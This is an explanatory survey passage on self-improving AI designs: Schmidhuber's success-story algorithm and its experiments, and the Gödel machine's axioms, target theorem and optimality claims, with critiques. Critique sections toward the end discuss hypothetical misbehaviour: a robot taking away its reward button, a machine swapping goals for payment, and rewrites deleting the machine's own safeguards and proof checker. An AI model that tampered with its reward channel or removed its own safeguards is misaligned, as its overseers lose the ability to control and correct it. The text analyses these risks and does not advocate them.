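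The rate since time 40 is an average of the 0.8 per step the learner earned between times 40 and 80 and the 0.4 per step it earned afterward. The rate since time 80 can exceed this average only if it exceeds 0.8. So the algorithm in effect keeps a block of changes if the learner has earned reward faster since the changes than in the stretch just before them.

Time spent on learning counts too, so a change that requires a long computation has to earn enough afterwards to make up for it.

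### The experiments of 1997

Schmidhuber and colleagues first tested universal search on its own, in a maze with 952 free fields. A program could check only whether the way was blocked ahead or free to the left or right. The search had eight instructions for walking and turning and a ninth for repeating earlier instructions. After about 97 million steps, it found a shortest path, 127 steps long, with a program that walks to the fifth opening on the left and turns left, six times in all.

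Random search and two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, never solved the maze within a billion steps. But they lacked the repeat instruction, which the successful program uses twice. A third version of Q-learning, which could tell all 952 positions apart, took only about 695,000 steps.

The next experiment included the success-story algorithm and used a smaller maze with seven goals. The learner spent ten rounds finding goals 1 to 4, then ten rounds each on goals 1 to 5, 1 to 6 and 1 to 7. It used an adaptive form of universal search, which raises the probabilities of the instructions in every program that succeeds. The table shows how many thousand steps each method took in its first round with each set of goals.

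| Method | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive search, probabilities reset for each set | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| The same with the success-story algorithm | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| Adaptive search, probabilities carried over | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| The same with the success-story algorithm | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

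Most of the improvement came from adapting the probabilities, which cut the steps for all seven goals from 27.8 million to 289,000. The success-story algorithm reduced them further, to 230,000. It helped most on goals 1 to 6, where it more than halved the number of steps. After goal 5, the probabilities strongly favoured the shortest program for that goal, which was a poor starting point for goal 6. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes to the probabilities, and the learner found goal 6 sooner.

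The researchers had tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, separately for each method. With probabilities carried over, adaptive search alone worked at low learning rates but failed on many goals at higher ones. With the success-story algorithm, it solved every task at all the rates they tried, from 0.01 to 0.95. This robustness may matter more in practice than the faster times, because a learner facing an unknown series of tasks cannot tune its learning rate on them first.

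The learning rule was fixed in those maze runs. The researchers tested incremental self-improvement, where the policy edits itself, on a series of arithmetic tasks that became harder as the learner's reward rate rose. The learner had 50 program cells and seven instructions. It first had to compute $x+y$ and $x+y-z$, then the second, fourth and eighth powers of $x+y-z$. After about 100 million trials it could compute the eighth power almost perfectly, with a program of six instructions.

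The researchers estimate that random search would need about $10^{17}$ trials for the last task alone, a billion times as many as the learner used. This is weak evidence that self-modification helped, because the learner also benefited from the easier tasks that came first. A better baseline would have been a learner with a fixed learning rule trained on the same series of tasks, but they report no such run.

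The learner changed its own probabilities about 500,000 times, and only about 200 of those changes were still in force at the end. It greatly increased its use of the self-modifying instruction early in its life and reduced it when there was little left to learn. The researchers admit that it is hard to tell how much the learner used self-modification to get better at self-modification, as recursive self-improvement would require.

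They also summarise two experiments with several learners. In one, from 1996, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before one of them could reach a goal. At first they reached it about once in 300,000 cycles. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial had become 60 times shorter. Several versions of Q-learning could not solve the same task. In the other experiment, three agents chased one another, each gaining a point for a catch and losing one when caught. Although its opponents were also improving, each agent lost points more and more slowly, so it still built up a history of surviving changes.

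*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) returned to the method, in which the learner has to assemble a long sequence of elementary instructions to do what a neural network does in one pass. To address this practical weakness, the paper gave the policy a neural network for perception, along with instructions for using and modifying it. The success-story algorithm still decided which changes to keep.

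### Luck, changing environments and the timing of checkpoints

Because the algorithm counts all the reward since a change, an early change can get credit for what it makes possible later. Suppose a change brings no reward itself but makes the learner more likely to find a second change, which doubles its reward. Both changes survive if the next checkpoint comes after the reward has doubled. If a checkpoint comes between them, the reward rate has not yet risen, and the algorithm undoes the first change before it can lead to the second. No fixed schedule of checkpoints suits every delay, so Schmidhuber let the policy influence the timing. In the arithmetic experiment, however, the researchers fixed the checkpoint at five rewards after each series of changes.

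A long wait for a checkpoint can also cause the algorithm to undo a good change. In the example with changes at times 40 and 80, suppose the later change had cut the reward to 0.1 per step and the next checkpoint came only at time 240. The total reward would be 58. The rate since time 40 would be 48/200 = 0.24, just below the 0.242 since the start, so the algorithm would undo both changes, although the learner had earned 0.8 per step between the two changes. In incremental self-improvement, checkpoints depend on rewards arriving, so a learner whose changes have cut off its reward completely has no checkpoint until it earns something again.

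A before-and-after comparison doesn't show what caused a difference. If the change at time 80 had done nothing, but a lucky run had brought 20 points by time 100, the rate since the change would have been 1.0 and the learner would have kept the change. The same would happen if the tasks had become easier at time 80. The learner can correct the error at a later checkpoint if the reward falls again. In an environment that keeps getting worse whatever the learner does, even useful changes fail the test, and Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that their method makes little sense there.

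The chain of inequalities holds after every checkpoint, but it describes only the reward already collected. To act on it, the learner has to assume that changes which have helped so far will keep helping. The researchers say that no algorithm, including theirs, can guarantee in general environments that reward will keep rising or that the learner will find the best policy. They also cannot say how fast the learner will improve. Schmidhuber turned to the Gödel machine because nothing guaranteed that the changes were the best possible.

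## How the Gödel machine is built

The Gödel machine needs a proof before it makes a change, whereas the success-story algorithm judges a change by the reward that follows. The machine's initial software divides the processor's time between an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine's own future. When the searcher finds a proof that a rewrite is worth making, the machine carries it out. The rewrite may replace the searcher itself.

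Schmidhuber published the design in 2003 and revised it until 2006. In *Gödel Machine*, an online lecture for Serious Science, he explains that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine with the right software.

### The machine's state and its initial software

The machine has one life, which consists of $T$ cycles. The contents of its memory and registers at cycle $t$ form a single string of bits, the state $s(t)$, and $Env(t)$ is the state of its environment. In each cycle the hardware performs one elementary operation, according to a fixed function $F$:

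$$s(t) = F(s(t-1),\, Env(t-1)).$$

Some stretches of the string have names. The table shows what can write to each of them before the first rewrite.

| Part of the state | What it holds | What can write to it at first |
|---|---|---|
| *time* | The number of the current cycle | The hardware |
| *x* | The latest input | The environment, when a program requests an input |
| *y* | The latest output, such as a control signal for a robot | The problem solver |
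| *p* | The software | Nothing |
| *proof* | The theorems of the current attempt | Proof-writing programs, through special instructions |
| *switchprog* | The program that would carry out the proposed rewrite | Proof-writing programs, through a special instruction |
| *switchbit* | 0, or 1 once the machine is committed to the rewrite | The instruction check() |

The initial software $p(1)$ contains the problem solver $e(1)$, the proof searcher and the axioms. The problem solver turns inputs into outputs and can be any known method, from a simple reinforcement learner to Hutter's AIXI(t,l). The problem solver gets a fixed fraction of the time and the proof searcher gets the rest. Bas Steunebrink, who was working on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group, called the two parts the Solver and the Searcher, and added a Scheduler that switches between them (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Bas Steunebrink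 on Self-Reflective Programming*). The Searcher can inspect and rewrite the code of all three.

The usual utility function is the expected sum of the rewards from the present cycle to the end of the machine's life. A designer can express different goals by choosing when rewards arrive. To have the machine find the shortest round trip through a network, the designer gives it a single reward at time $T$, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best trip it has found. To have it settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the designer sets the reward to $1/t$, where $t$ is the time the machine takes to produce and check a proof or disproof.

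Schmidhuber also describes a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and must find hidden depots to refuel. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which lasts at most 100 years and ends sooner if the tank runs dry or the robot falls off a cliff. A rewrite that makes the robot better at finding petrol can therefore raise its utility by extending its lifetime.

### Six kinds of axiom

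The searcher can prove something about the machine's future only if the axioms describe the machine and its surroundings. They fall into six kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe $F$, that is, how each instruction changes the state. The searcher runs on the same hardware, so these axioms also make it possible to predict what the searcher will do.
- Reward axioms fix which inputs count as reward or punishment, what computations and actions cost, and how all this adds up over a life. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward over a stretch of time is the reward in its first cycle plus the total for the remaining cycles.
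- Environment axioms limit how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs. They may assume only that some computable probability distribution governs the responses, or they may describe a completely predictable environment.
- Uncertainty and string axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus, probability and statistics, with rules for handling strings of bits.
- Initial state axioms record what the memory contained at the start, for example that bits 7 to 9 were 010.
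- Utility axioms define the utility function $u$.

Together, they allow proofs about an uncertain future. In one of Schmidhuber's sample theorems, if certain bits of the state and the input have given values, then there is a probability above 99.8% that six bits of the input will show a particular pattern at some point within the next 15,597 cycles.

A designer can take the hardware axioms from the processor's specification, but has to choose the environment axioms without fully knowing the environment. Weak assumptions are more likely to be true, but they support fewer proofs. If the designer assumes that the environment is predictable, proofs are easy to find, but they are worthless if that assumption is wrong.

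### How a program can contain its own description

The initial state axioms describe $p(1)$, and they are part of $p(1)$. This looks impossible. If a program stored a complete copy of itself, the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Schmidhuber's answer is that a program can include a routine that prints the whole program. An instruction in English can do the same:

> Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks:"

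Anyone who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The instruction avoids endless nesting because the text in quotation marks is printed twice, first as the first half of the copy and then as the second. A computer program can use the same trick however much other code it contains.

The axioms need not be stored as a list. If $p(1)$ has a million bits, it contains about 500 billion stretches of consecutive bits, and each gives an axiom of the form "bits $m$ to $n$ were $z$ at time 1". A short routine can generate any of these axioms when a proof needs it.

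Schmidhuber allows the description of the machine to be incomplete. Many theorems about the machine's behaviour hold whatever the exact initial contents of its memory, and the machine can read its memory while it runs.

### The six instructions for writing proofs

The searcher does not write proofs directly. It runs proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A proof technique can read any part of the state, including the inputs and the code of $p$, but its ordinary instructions can write only to a scratch area. Six special instructions do the rest:

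1. get-axiom(n) adds the $n$-th axiom to the proof.
2. apply-rule(k, m, n) applies inference rule $k$ to lines $m$ and $n$ of the proof and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those lines, the searcher stops the proof technique.
3. delete-theorem(m) removes line $m$ to free memory. Later steps can no longer use that line.
4. set-switchprog(m, n) copies a stretch of the scratch area into switchprog, which makes it the candidate for the next rewrite.
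5. state2theorem(m, n) reads bits $m$ to $n$ of the state and adds a theorem recording their value at a particular time.
6. check() tests whether the last line of the proof justifies a rewrite and, if so, starts it.

A proof technique supplies only numbers, which pick out an axiom, a rule, some earlier lines or a stretch of memory. Code in $p(1)$ uses them to produce each new line of the proof, so a proof technique can't enter an invalid step and the machine doesn't need a separate proof checker. A badly written proof technique can still waste time, but it can't prove a false statement from true axioms.

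Schmidhuber suggests that the axioms could let the machine accept specially marked inputs as theorems, so that a teacher could supply useful results without proof. He warns that this may be dangerous, though it could greatly speed up the search. If the teacher made a mistake, the machine could use the false result in a proof, just as it could use a false axiom.

### Turning observations into theorems

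With the first four instructions alone, the machine could deduce the contents of its memory only by working forward from its initial state, one cycle at a time, and it could never deduce what an unpredictable environment had done. The state2theorem instruction lets it turn direct observations of its current state into theorems. Schmidhuber points out that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it prints.

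Every observation carries a time. For example, a call at cycle 7,770,000 might add the theorem

$$s_{6:9}(7775555) = 1001,$$

which records that bits 6 to 9 had the value 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The 5,555 cycles in between are the time the instruction needs to run an initial check and read the clock. Without a time label, the theorem would become false as soon as the bits changed, and a second reading would contradict the first.

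Some parts of the memory change while the machine is reading them. These include the instruction pointer, which records where the processor is in the program, and the reading routine's own variables. So state2theorem first checks whether the requested bits will stay the same during the read, and adds no theorem if they might change. The hardware could help by regularly copying fast-changing values into a reserved area, and a proof can sometimes work out a value from the code without observing it. Some values may still be impossible to obtain.

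Steunebrink dealt with the same problem in Sleight, a programming system he built as a platform for a Gödel machine. By default, Sleight interrupts a process before inspecting it, and on an average desktop computer it has about 50 million opportunities a second to do so. It also allows a process to observe another process, or itself, without interrupting it. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the data may then change during reasoning, although automated reasoning methods commonly assume that they stay the same.

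### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for one kind of statement, the target theorem. It has the form

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big].$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the state stays as it is at time $t_1$ except for the value of switchbit. On the left, switchbit is 1 and the machine runs switchprog. On the right, it is 0 and the machine keeps running its present software, including the search for other rewrites. The theorem is therefore that switching at $t_1$ yields more utility than continuing unchanged, and because continuing includes that search, the comparison also takes other possible rewrites into account.

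The time $t_1$ lies in the future because the machine keeps running while it works on the proof. A proof about its state at the start of the attempt would be out of date by the time it was finished. The value of a rewrite also depends on how much of the machine's lifetime is left, so a theorem that is true for one cycle may be false for a later one.

When a proof technique calls check(), the instruction does the following:

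1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. It works out whether it can set switchbit to 1 before $t_1$. If not, it stops and nothing changes.
3. It sets switchbit to 1.
4. It waits until $t_1$ has passed, so that switchbit really has the value 1 at that time, as the left side of the inequality requires.
5. It hands control to switchprog.

In the initial software there is no other way to set switchbit or to start switchprog.

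The proof doesn't require full knowledge of the state at $t_1$, which is usually unavailable in advance. Schmidhuber sketches a proof in two parts. The first establishes a few relevant facts about that state, such as that switchprog will still contain a certain string and that $p$ will still be the initial software. The second shows that the inequality holds whenever these facts do. The target theorem then follows by *modus ponens*.

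The proof also doesn't have to calculate either utility, only show which is higher. If a change doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes negligible time to make, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will bring.

In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) also offers a relaxed version that replaces $>$ with $\geq$, so the machine makes any change it can prove will do no harm.

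### Bias-Optimal Proof Search

Schmidhuber's initial searcher, Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), applies universal search to proof techniques, whereas HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) go through proofs in order of length. Each proof technique $w$ has a probability $P(w)$, for example $K^{-l}$ for a technique of $l$ instructions when there are $K$ possible instructions. BIOPS runs the techniques in phases, gives each one a time limit proportional to its probability, and undoes its changes to the scratch area before trying the next. Only check() can interrupt this routine.

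The advantage is greatest for proofs that are long but regular. Suppose a proof follows a loop in the machine's code through 1,000 rounds, with much the same lines for each, and takes up 100,000 bits. There are more than $10^{30,000}$ strings of that length, so a search that tried strings in order of length would never reach it. But suppose a program of eight instructions, in a language that has 32, can write the proof in a million steps. The program's probability is $32^{-8} = 2^{-40}$, so the search runs it to completion in phase 60, after at most $2^{61}$ steps in all. A computer that performs 10 trillion steps a second would take less than three days.

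A proof without such a pattern has no short proof technique, so BIOPS has little advantage. If a technique needs 100 instructions to write the proof, its probability falls to $2^{-500}$ and the search is again infeasible.

A proof technique can read the clock, the latest inputs and other parts of the state, so it may write different proofs on different occasions, unlike the programs tested in ordinary universal search, which give the same result every time. A technique can calculate a suitable $t_1$ from the current time, or wait for an informative input. The result of an experiment may also rule out many possible environments, so that many proofs are no longer worth looking for.

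If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can use OOPS from then on, which lets later proof techniques build on earlier ones that succeeded.

A designer could start the machine with a proof searcher other than BIOPS, and the machine can replace BIOPS if it proves that doing so would increase its expected utility.

### From candidate to rewrite: the lever

The lever environment, where AIXI(t,l) loses reward by completing its set-up phase first, is Schmidhuber's example of a case in which the benefit of a rewrite should be easy to prove. If AIXI(t,l) is only the problem solver inside a Gödel machine, the machine can act on such a proof. Schmidhuber does not write the proof out. With invented numbers, the process could look like this:

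1. At cycle 40 million, the searcher starts a proof technique. The technique writes a short program into the scratch area, which would replace the problem solver with a loop that presses the lever every ten cycles. It calls set-switchprog to make this program the candidate.
2. It chooses cycle 41 million as $t_1$. It adds the axioms about the lever and the hardware to the proof and uses state2theorem to record the relevant code.
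3. It proves that switchprog would need 1,000 cycles to install the loop. If a billion cycles remain after $t_1$ and each press earns 1, switching yields (1,000,000,000 − 1,000)/10 = 99,999,900.
4. It proves an upper limit for continuing. The set-up earns nothing, but the limit is not zero, because the searcher might find another rewrite after $t_1$ and the machine could start pressing the lever then. Suppose the searcher's code shows that this would take at least 5,000 cycles. Since no behaviour earns more than 1 every ten cycles, continuing yields at most 99,999,500.
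5. From these two results it derives the target theorem, and at cycle 40.6 million it calls check(). There is still time, so check() sets switchbit to 1, waits for cycle 41 million to pass and hands control to switchprog.
6. Switchprog overwrites the problem solver, and the machine starts pressing the lever.

If the proof had taken until cycle 41.2 million, check() would have stopped without changing anything. A proof technique that left more time could still succeed later.

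The hard part is the upper limit in step 4, because the proof has to cover whatever the present software might do after further searching, as well as show that the lever beats the set-up. The proof is short here only because the environment sets a simple maximum on reward. In a richer environment, a later rewrite might earn far more than the candidate, and the proof would have to account for that possibility.

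If running the searcher slows down the lever, switchprog might delete the searcher as well. Schmidhuber writes that in certain uninteresting environments, a machine maximises its reward by "becoming dumb".

### What the machine may rewrite

A switchprog may overwrite any part of the software. The condition is always a proof of the target theorem, using the axioms and the utility function that the machine has at the time. Schmidhuber's examples include:

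- The division of time. The machine might give the problem solver more time and the searcher less, or the reverse.
- The problem solver. A new version might carry out experiments to learn about the environment. An experiment can be worth its expected cost even if its result turns out to favour carrying on as before.
- The proof searcher. The machine might speed up a subroutine, or change the probabilities of proof techniques so that useful ones come up sooner.
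- The axioms. The machine might add a theorem that it has already derived, to save deriving it again.
- The utility function and the target theorem. Their new versions must be better by the standard of the old ones.

The machine can replace the utility function on this list, but the utilities on both sides of the target theorem come from the old function. This guards against the apparent risk that the machine will adopt a function that assigns enormous rewards to doing nothing. In the lever environment, a machine that switched to such a function would stop pressing the lever, which is a loss by the old function. A formula that always gives the same values as the old one but takes less time to calculate might pass this test.

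The machine might even extend its hardware. If its expected lifetime is 100 years, it might prove that spending ten years building faster computers would increase its total reward.

Limited rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now. It can then make a small change to its policy that sends it out of the door and alters nothing else, and work out the route on the way. Schmidhuber uses the relaxed target theorem for this example, so the agent has to prove only that the change will not make things worse.

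### What stays fixed

Most of the safeguards are guaranteed only until the machine first rewrites itself. The restriction of proof techniques to the scratch area, the six instructions, the form of the target theorem and even the routine that waits for $t_1$ are all part of $p(1)$. A switchprog can remove any of them, provided the machine has proved that running this switchprog is better than carrying on.

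The hardware determines the rest. No program can directly set the clock or the input $x$, and $F$ determines the effect of every instruction. If the hardware is a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that theorists use, software also can't directly set the control unit's internal state.

Schmidhuber claims that the Gödel machine has no unmodifiable software, unlike HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l), which have fixed proof searchers. The claim depends on what counts as hardware. He allows a program on an ordinary computer to imitate the machine's hardware, and the machine can't change that program. In Sleight, a process can read and alter its own code and can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine, the program that runs all Sleight code. The virtual machine would in effect be the hardware of a Gödel machine written in Sleight.

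Real hardware also has faults. A faulty memory cell could turn a correct observation into a false theorem, and the hardware axioms would describe that cell incorrectly. Schmidhuber suggests treating the hardware as probabilistic, like the environment. The expected utility would then also average over possible faults, and a proof would show only that a statement is true with a certain probability.

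## What the Gödel machine's optimality theorem proves

A program that installs every improvement it can prove might accept a small one now and miss a much larger one it would have found later. Search methods that always take the next step up have this weakness and can get stuck at a local optimum, a point that is better than everything nearby but worse than something further away. Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine avoids the problem because a proof of the target theorem already takes later rewrites into account. He calls this result the Global Optimality Theorem.

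### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that a formal language can express the utility function $u$ and that the axioms are consistent. If both assumptions hold and the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, then starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

The proof is short:

1. At time $t_1$ the machine can either run the switchprog or leave its software as it is.
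2. Software that stays as it is goes on searching. The utility of leaving it alone therefore includes whatever the machine would gain from all the switchprogs it would find later, even if there are infinitely many.
3. The target theorem is that running the switchprog has the higher utility of the two. If waiting for a better rewrite were worth more, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

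Step 3 assumes that every target theorem the machine proves is true, which consistency alone does not guarantee. Apart from this assumption, the result comes close to restating the target theorem.

The theorem applies only to rewrites the machine carries out. It doesn't show that the machine will ever find one, and it also holds for a machine that never rewrites itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a routine earns a reward of 1 every 100 steps and the machine has 1,000,000 steps left. The searcher has found a rewrite that cuts the routine to 50 steps. Installing it takes 10,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. If the search continues, it will find a 25-step version after another 100,000 steps, and installing that version also takes 10,000 steps. The search runs in parallel without slowing the routine, continues during an installation, and will find nothing else useful.

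The rewrite could either delete the searcher or keep it, so there are three options:

| Option | Reward before the 25-step version | Reward with the 25-step version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100,000/100 = 1,000 | 890,000/25 = 35,600 | 36,600 |
| Switch now, delete the searcher | 990,000/50 = 19,800 | None | 19,800 |
| Switch now, keep the searcher | 90,000/50 = 1,800 | 890,000/25 = 35,600 | 37,400 |

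The old routine would earn only 10,000 if the machine never changed it, so a test that compared the new routine with the old one would approve the rewrite whether it deleted the searcher or kept it. The target theorem compares the rewrite with waiting, which would earn 36,600. The rewrite that deletes the searcher would earn 16,800 less than waiting, and the one that keeps it would earn 800 more.

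The machine can't calculate these totals because it has not yet found the 25-step version, so it needs an argument that holds whatever the search finds. Let $d$ be the number of steps until the searcher finds its next useful rewrite. If the searcher still works as before after the switch, it finds that rewrite at the same step whether or not the machine switches, and the machine earns the same from then on. In the first $d$ steps, waiting earns $d/100$ and switching earns $(d - 10{,}000)/50$, provided the installation has finished by then. Switching earns more if $d$ is more than 20,000.

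To prove the target theorem this way, the machine would have to show that it will find no useful rewrite in the next 20,000 steps. This might follow from the searcher's schedule, for example if none of the remaining proof techniques can finish that soon. The machine would also have to show that the changed software would later find and install the same rewrites at the same times. That is harder, because the searcher would then need a different proof, about replacing a 50-step routine instead of a 100-step one. Löb's theorem makes it difficult for a machine to prove in general that it can trust such later proofs.

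Counting later rewrites can also help a candidate that only prepares the way for a better change. A Gödel machine could make the first change at once if it could prove that the second would follow and make up for any loss from the first. The success-story algorithm may keep or undo such a preparatory change depending on when a checkpoint occurs.

### Consistent axioms may still be false

A Gödel machine can have consistent axioms and still lose reward by acting on its proofs, like the spam filter whose axioms overestimated future spam. In the worked example, the hardware axioms might describe every memory access as equally fast, even though the new routine's data does not fit into the fast part of the real memory. If the routine then takes 200 steps instead of 50, the rewrite halves the machine's income. The theorem therefore requires sound axioms, or at least axioms that prove only true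 target theorems.

Consistent axioms can be false in pure mathematics too. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent after one adds the axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, even though that axiom is false.

A false axiom can also lead to a contradiction later, because the machine turns its observations into theorems. If the axioms imply that a certain input will be 0 and the machine reads a 1, it has a contradiction and can prove any target theorem.

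Schmidhuber notes that probabilities avoid some of these problems. If the axioms give the 0 a probability of 99.8%, then reading a 1 is surprising but doesn't contradict them. The axioms stay consistent, but they may still be wrong. If the real probability of a 0 was 5%, the machine has been using the wrong probability to compare its options.

Even true axioms guarantee only a higher expected utility, so a rewrite that was the right choice can still turn out badly by chance. The axioms may also leave open which of several probability distributions governs the environment, and rewriting might be better under one of them while waiting is better under another. The machine then needs a proof that covers all of them, or axioms that assign a weight to each.

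### What "globally optimal" leaves out

Schmidhuber describes a proved switchprog as the best of all possible relevant self-changes, given the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs. In the worked example, a 25-step version installed immediately would earn 990,000/25 = 39,600, more than any of the three options. The 50-step rewrite still counts as the best in this sense because the searcher hasn't yet found the 25-step version.

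A worse searcher makes it easier for a rewrite to be globally optimal. If the search needs $d$ steps to find the 25-step version, waiting earns

$$\frac{d}{100} + \frac{990{,}000 - d}{25} = 39{,}600 - 0.03\,d.$$

This falls below 19,800 once $d$ is more than 660,000. With a searcher that needs 700,000 steps, waiting earns 18,600, so the rewrite that deletes the searcher now satisfies the target theorem. The rewrite that keeps the searcher would earn 25,400. If the searcher were about to propose it, waiting would earn nearly 25,400 and the deletion would not satisfy the theorem. But if the searcher would not find it in time, deleting the searcher is globally optimal in the theorem's sense, even though a much better rewrite exists.

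The theorem can't be used to compare two Gödel machines. It holds both for a machine with a poor proof searcher and weak axioms and for one with a good searcher and strong axioms, though the second may get far more reward.

### Replacing "greater" with "at least as great"

In the relaxed version of the target theorem, the machine must prove only that switching is at least as good as waiting. The Global Optimality Theorem weakens accordingly and no longer guarantees that a rewrite is an improvement.

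The two versions give different results in the worked example if the searcher finds the 25-step version after exactly 20,000 steps. Waiting earns 200 and then 970,000/25 = 38,800, for a total of 39,000. Switching now and keeping the searcher earns 10,000/50 = 200 and then 38,800, which is the same total. Only the relaxed version lets the machine justify switching on these grounds.

The relaxed version can also make a proof possible when the exact numbers are unknown. If the machine can show only that the next useful rewrite will take at least 20,000 steps, it can prove that switching does no harm, but not that switching helps.

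However, the machine may then make pointless changes. It could replace a routine with an equally good one and later change it back, as long as this didn't reduce its reward. It could also delete a searcher that it had proved would find nothing more, even if it gained nothing by doing so. Neither change lowers the machine's expected utility if the axioms are true, but a long series of rewrites would no longer be evidence of progress.

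### Whether one proof covers every later change

Schmidhuber claims that the Gödel machine collapses all "meta-levels" into one. It can edit its own learning rule without a second program to check the edits and a third to check the second, because a proof of the target theorem shows that the rewrite is good for all the further self-modifications it affects.

The target theorem refers only to the next rewrite, which may delete the proof searcher and the instruction that checks proofs. Later changes would then not have to pass any test. Schmidhuber raises this objection himself and replies that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the later changes it makes possible. In his Serious Science lecture, he calls this the main point of the self-referential design.

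The reply works for the machine's total utility, but not for each later change taken separately. Suppose that in the worked example, the software that keeps its searcher will later make a bad change that reduces its utility by 500. It still gets 36,900 over its life, more than the 36,600 from waiting, so the target theorem remains true and the machine can switch. The proof allows destructive changes as long as the utility they lose is smaller than the gain from everything else.

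The collapse also doesn't save any work. A higher level could have checked each change when it came up, using the latest information. Without a higher level, the first proof has to account for all the changes in advance, at least well enough to show a net gain.

### Whether the machine can cheat by changing its goal

Schmidhuber says the machine cannot switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards in the near future, because the machine judges any replacement by its present utility function.

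He is right if the axioms are true. But the machine may be able to increase its rewards in ways its designer never wanted without changing its utility function, because its outputs affect the environment that sends the rewards. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button, the robot might be able to prove that taking the button away would increase its reward. A rewrite that made the robot take the button would then be an improvement under the original utility function.

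The machine could also have a good reason to adopt a different goal. For instance, a customer might inspect the machine's code and immediately pay a large reward to any machine that will serve the customer's goal from then on. If the old utility function values the payment more than what the machine loses afterwards, the change passes the test, even though the machine will then follow the new goal instead of the old one.

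### The restatement through Kleene's recursion theorem

In their 2026 preprint on introspection, Jiang Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) rebuilt Schmidhuber's design from a result by the logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene's second recursion theorem concerns any computable procedure $f$ that takes a program, always finishes and returns a program. For every such $f$ there is a program $e$ with

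$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)},$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that $e$ computes and $\simeq$ means that both sides give the same output for every input. In effect, $e$ can use its own source code. If $f$ turns any text into a program that prints the text, then $e$ is a program that prints itself.

The preprint builds $f$ from three parts. The first simulates a program for at most $T$ steps, because without a limit $f$ might never finish. The second evaluates the result, and the third writes a modified program. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that there is a program that simulates its own code, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself.

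To obtain a Gödel machine, the researchers make the second part accept a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose time $t_1$ has not yet passed, and they make the third part a bias-optimal proof search. They prove that every Gödel machine has a counterpart of this kind, and vice versa. The two counterparts start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and respond identically to the same inputs between rewrites.

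The researchers chose the two parts to do what the Gödel machine's own check and search do, so this equivalence is less surprising than it may sound. Their definition of equivalence also leaves out the extra time a simulation takes compared with running the code directly, although a Gödel machine's utility function would normally include it.

The preprint's argument for global optimality is Schmidhuber's, unchanged. It includes the same weak premise, that consistency guarantees that a proved target theorem is a true comparison of utilities. The routine that actually takes 200 steps is also a counterexample here.

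The restatement does show that little of the self-reference depends on proof. The same construction works with other ways of evaluating and modifying a program, such as genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning, but the optimality theorem does not apply to those versions.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program built this way can in principle reach any source code through a series of self-modifications. No safeguard inside the program is therefore permanent, because the program can also change the code that enforces it. A safeguard can hold unconditionally only if something outside the program enforces it, such as hardware that the program cannot alter. They point out that the Gödel machine can likewise rewrite the text of its axioms, which only its test for rewrites protects.

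### Whether people could do better without a proof

Schmidhuber says the limits of provability should not worry anyone, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". He argues similarly that even in an environment no computer could simulate, a finite proof may still identify the best strategy, and that if there is no such proof, people have no fundamental advantage over the machine.

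People often make useful changes without first proving that they will help. Engineers install a new routine because it has worked in a thousand trials, and banks use encryption that is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved. The expected value in the machine's utility function does not automatically account for this kind of mathematical uncertainty, because it averages over the ways the environment may react, not over whether unproved statements are true.

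Schmidhuber answers doubts about an uncertain world by arguing that the machine can have axioms about uncertainty. Machine learning researchers already prove theorems about expected rewards in random environments, and a machine with suitable axioms could do the same. It might then use the thousand trials to prove that the new routine has the higher expected utility. He suggests that people had better be probabilistic Gödel machines themselves, though he says he does not know whether they are. He adds that the way people handle uncertainty seems to differ substantially from traditional logic and probability.

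This reply helps only if the axioms connect the trials with future performance. Someone has to choose those axioms, and can't justify the choice with a proof from the same axioms. At the end of his 2009 article, Schmidhuber states the claim more narrowly, saying that if no provably good, globally optimal rewrite exists, people won't find one either. That is hard to dispute if people and the machine use the same axioms, but people can change theirs more freely. The machine may replace an axiom only if the old axioms prove that the replacement is useful. A mathematician or an engineer can adopt a new assumption because it has held in every case so far, and drop it if it fails.

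## Improvements that cannot be proved, and the cost of proving the rest

A Gödel machine can miss a useful rewrite for three reasons. There may be no proof that the rewrite is useful, however well the axioms describe the world. A proof may exist but take more time to find than the rewrite's benefit justifies. Or the axioms may omit facts about the hardware, the software or the environment that the proof needs. The first reason, a limit of logic, is the most famous but probably matters least in practice.

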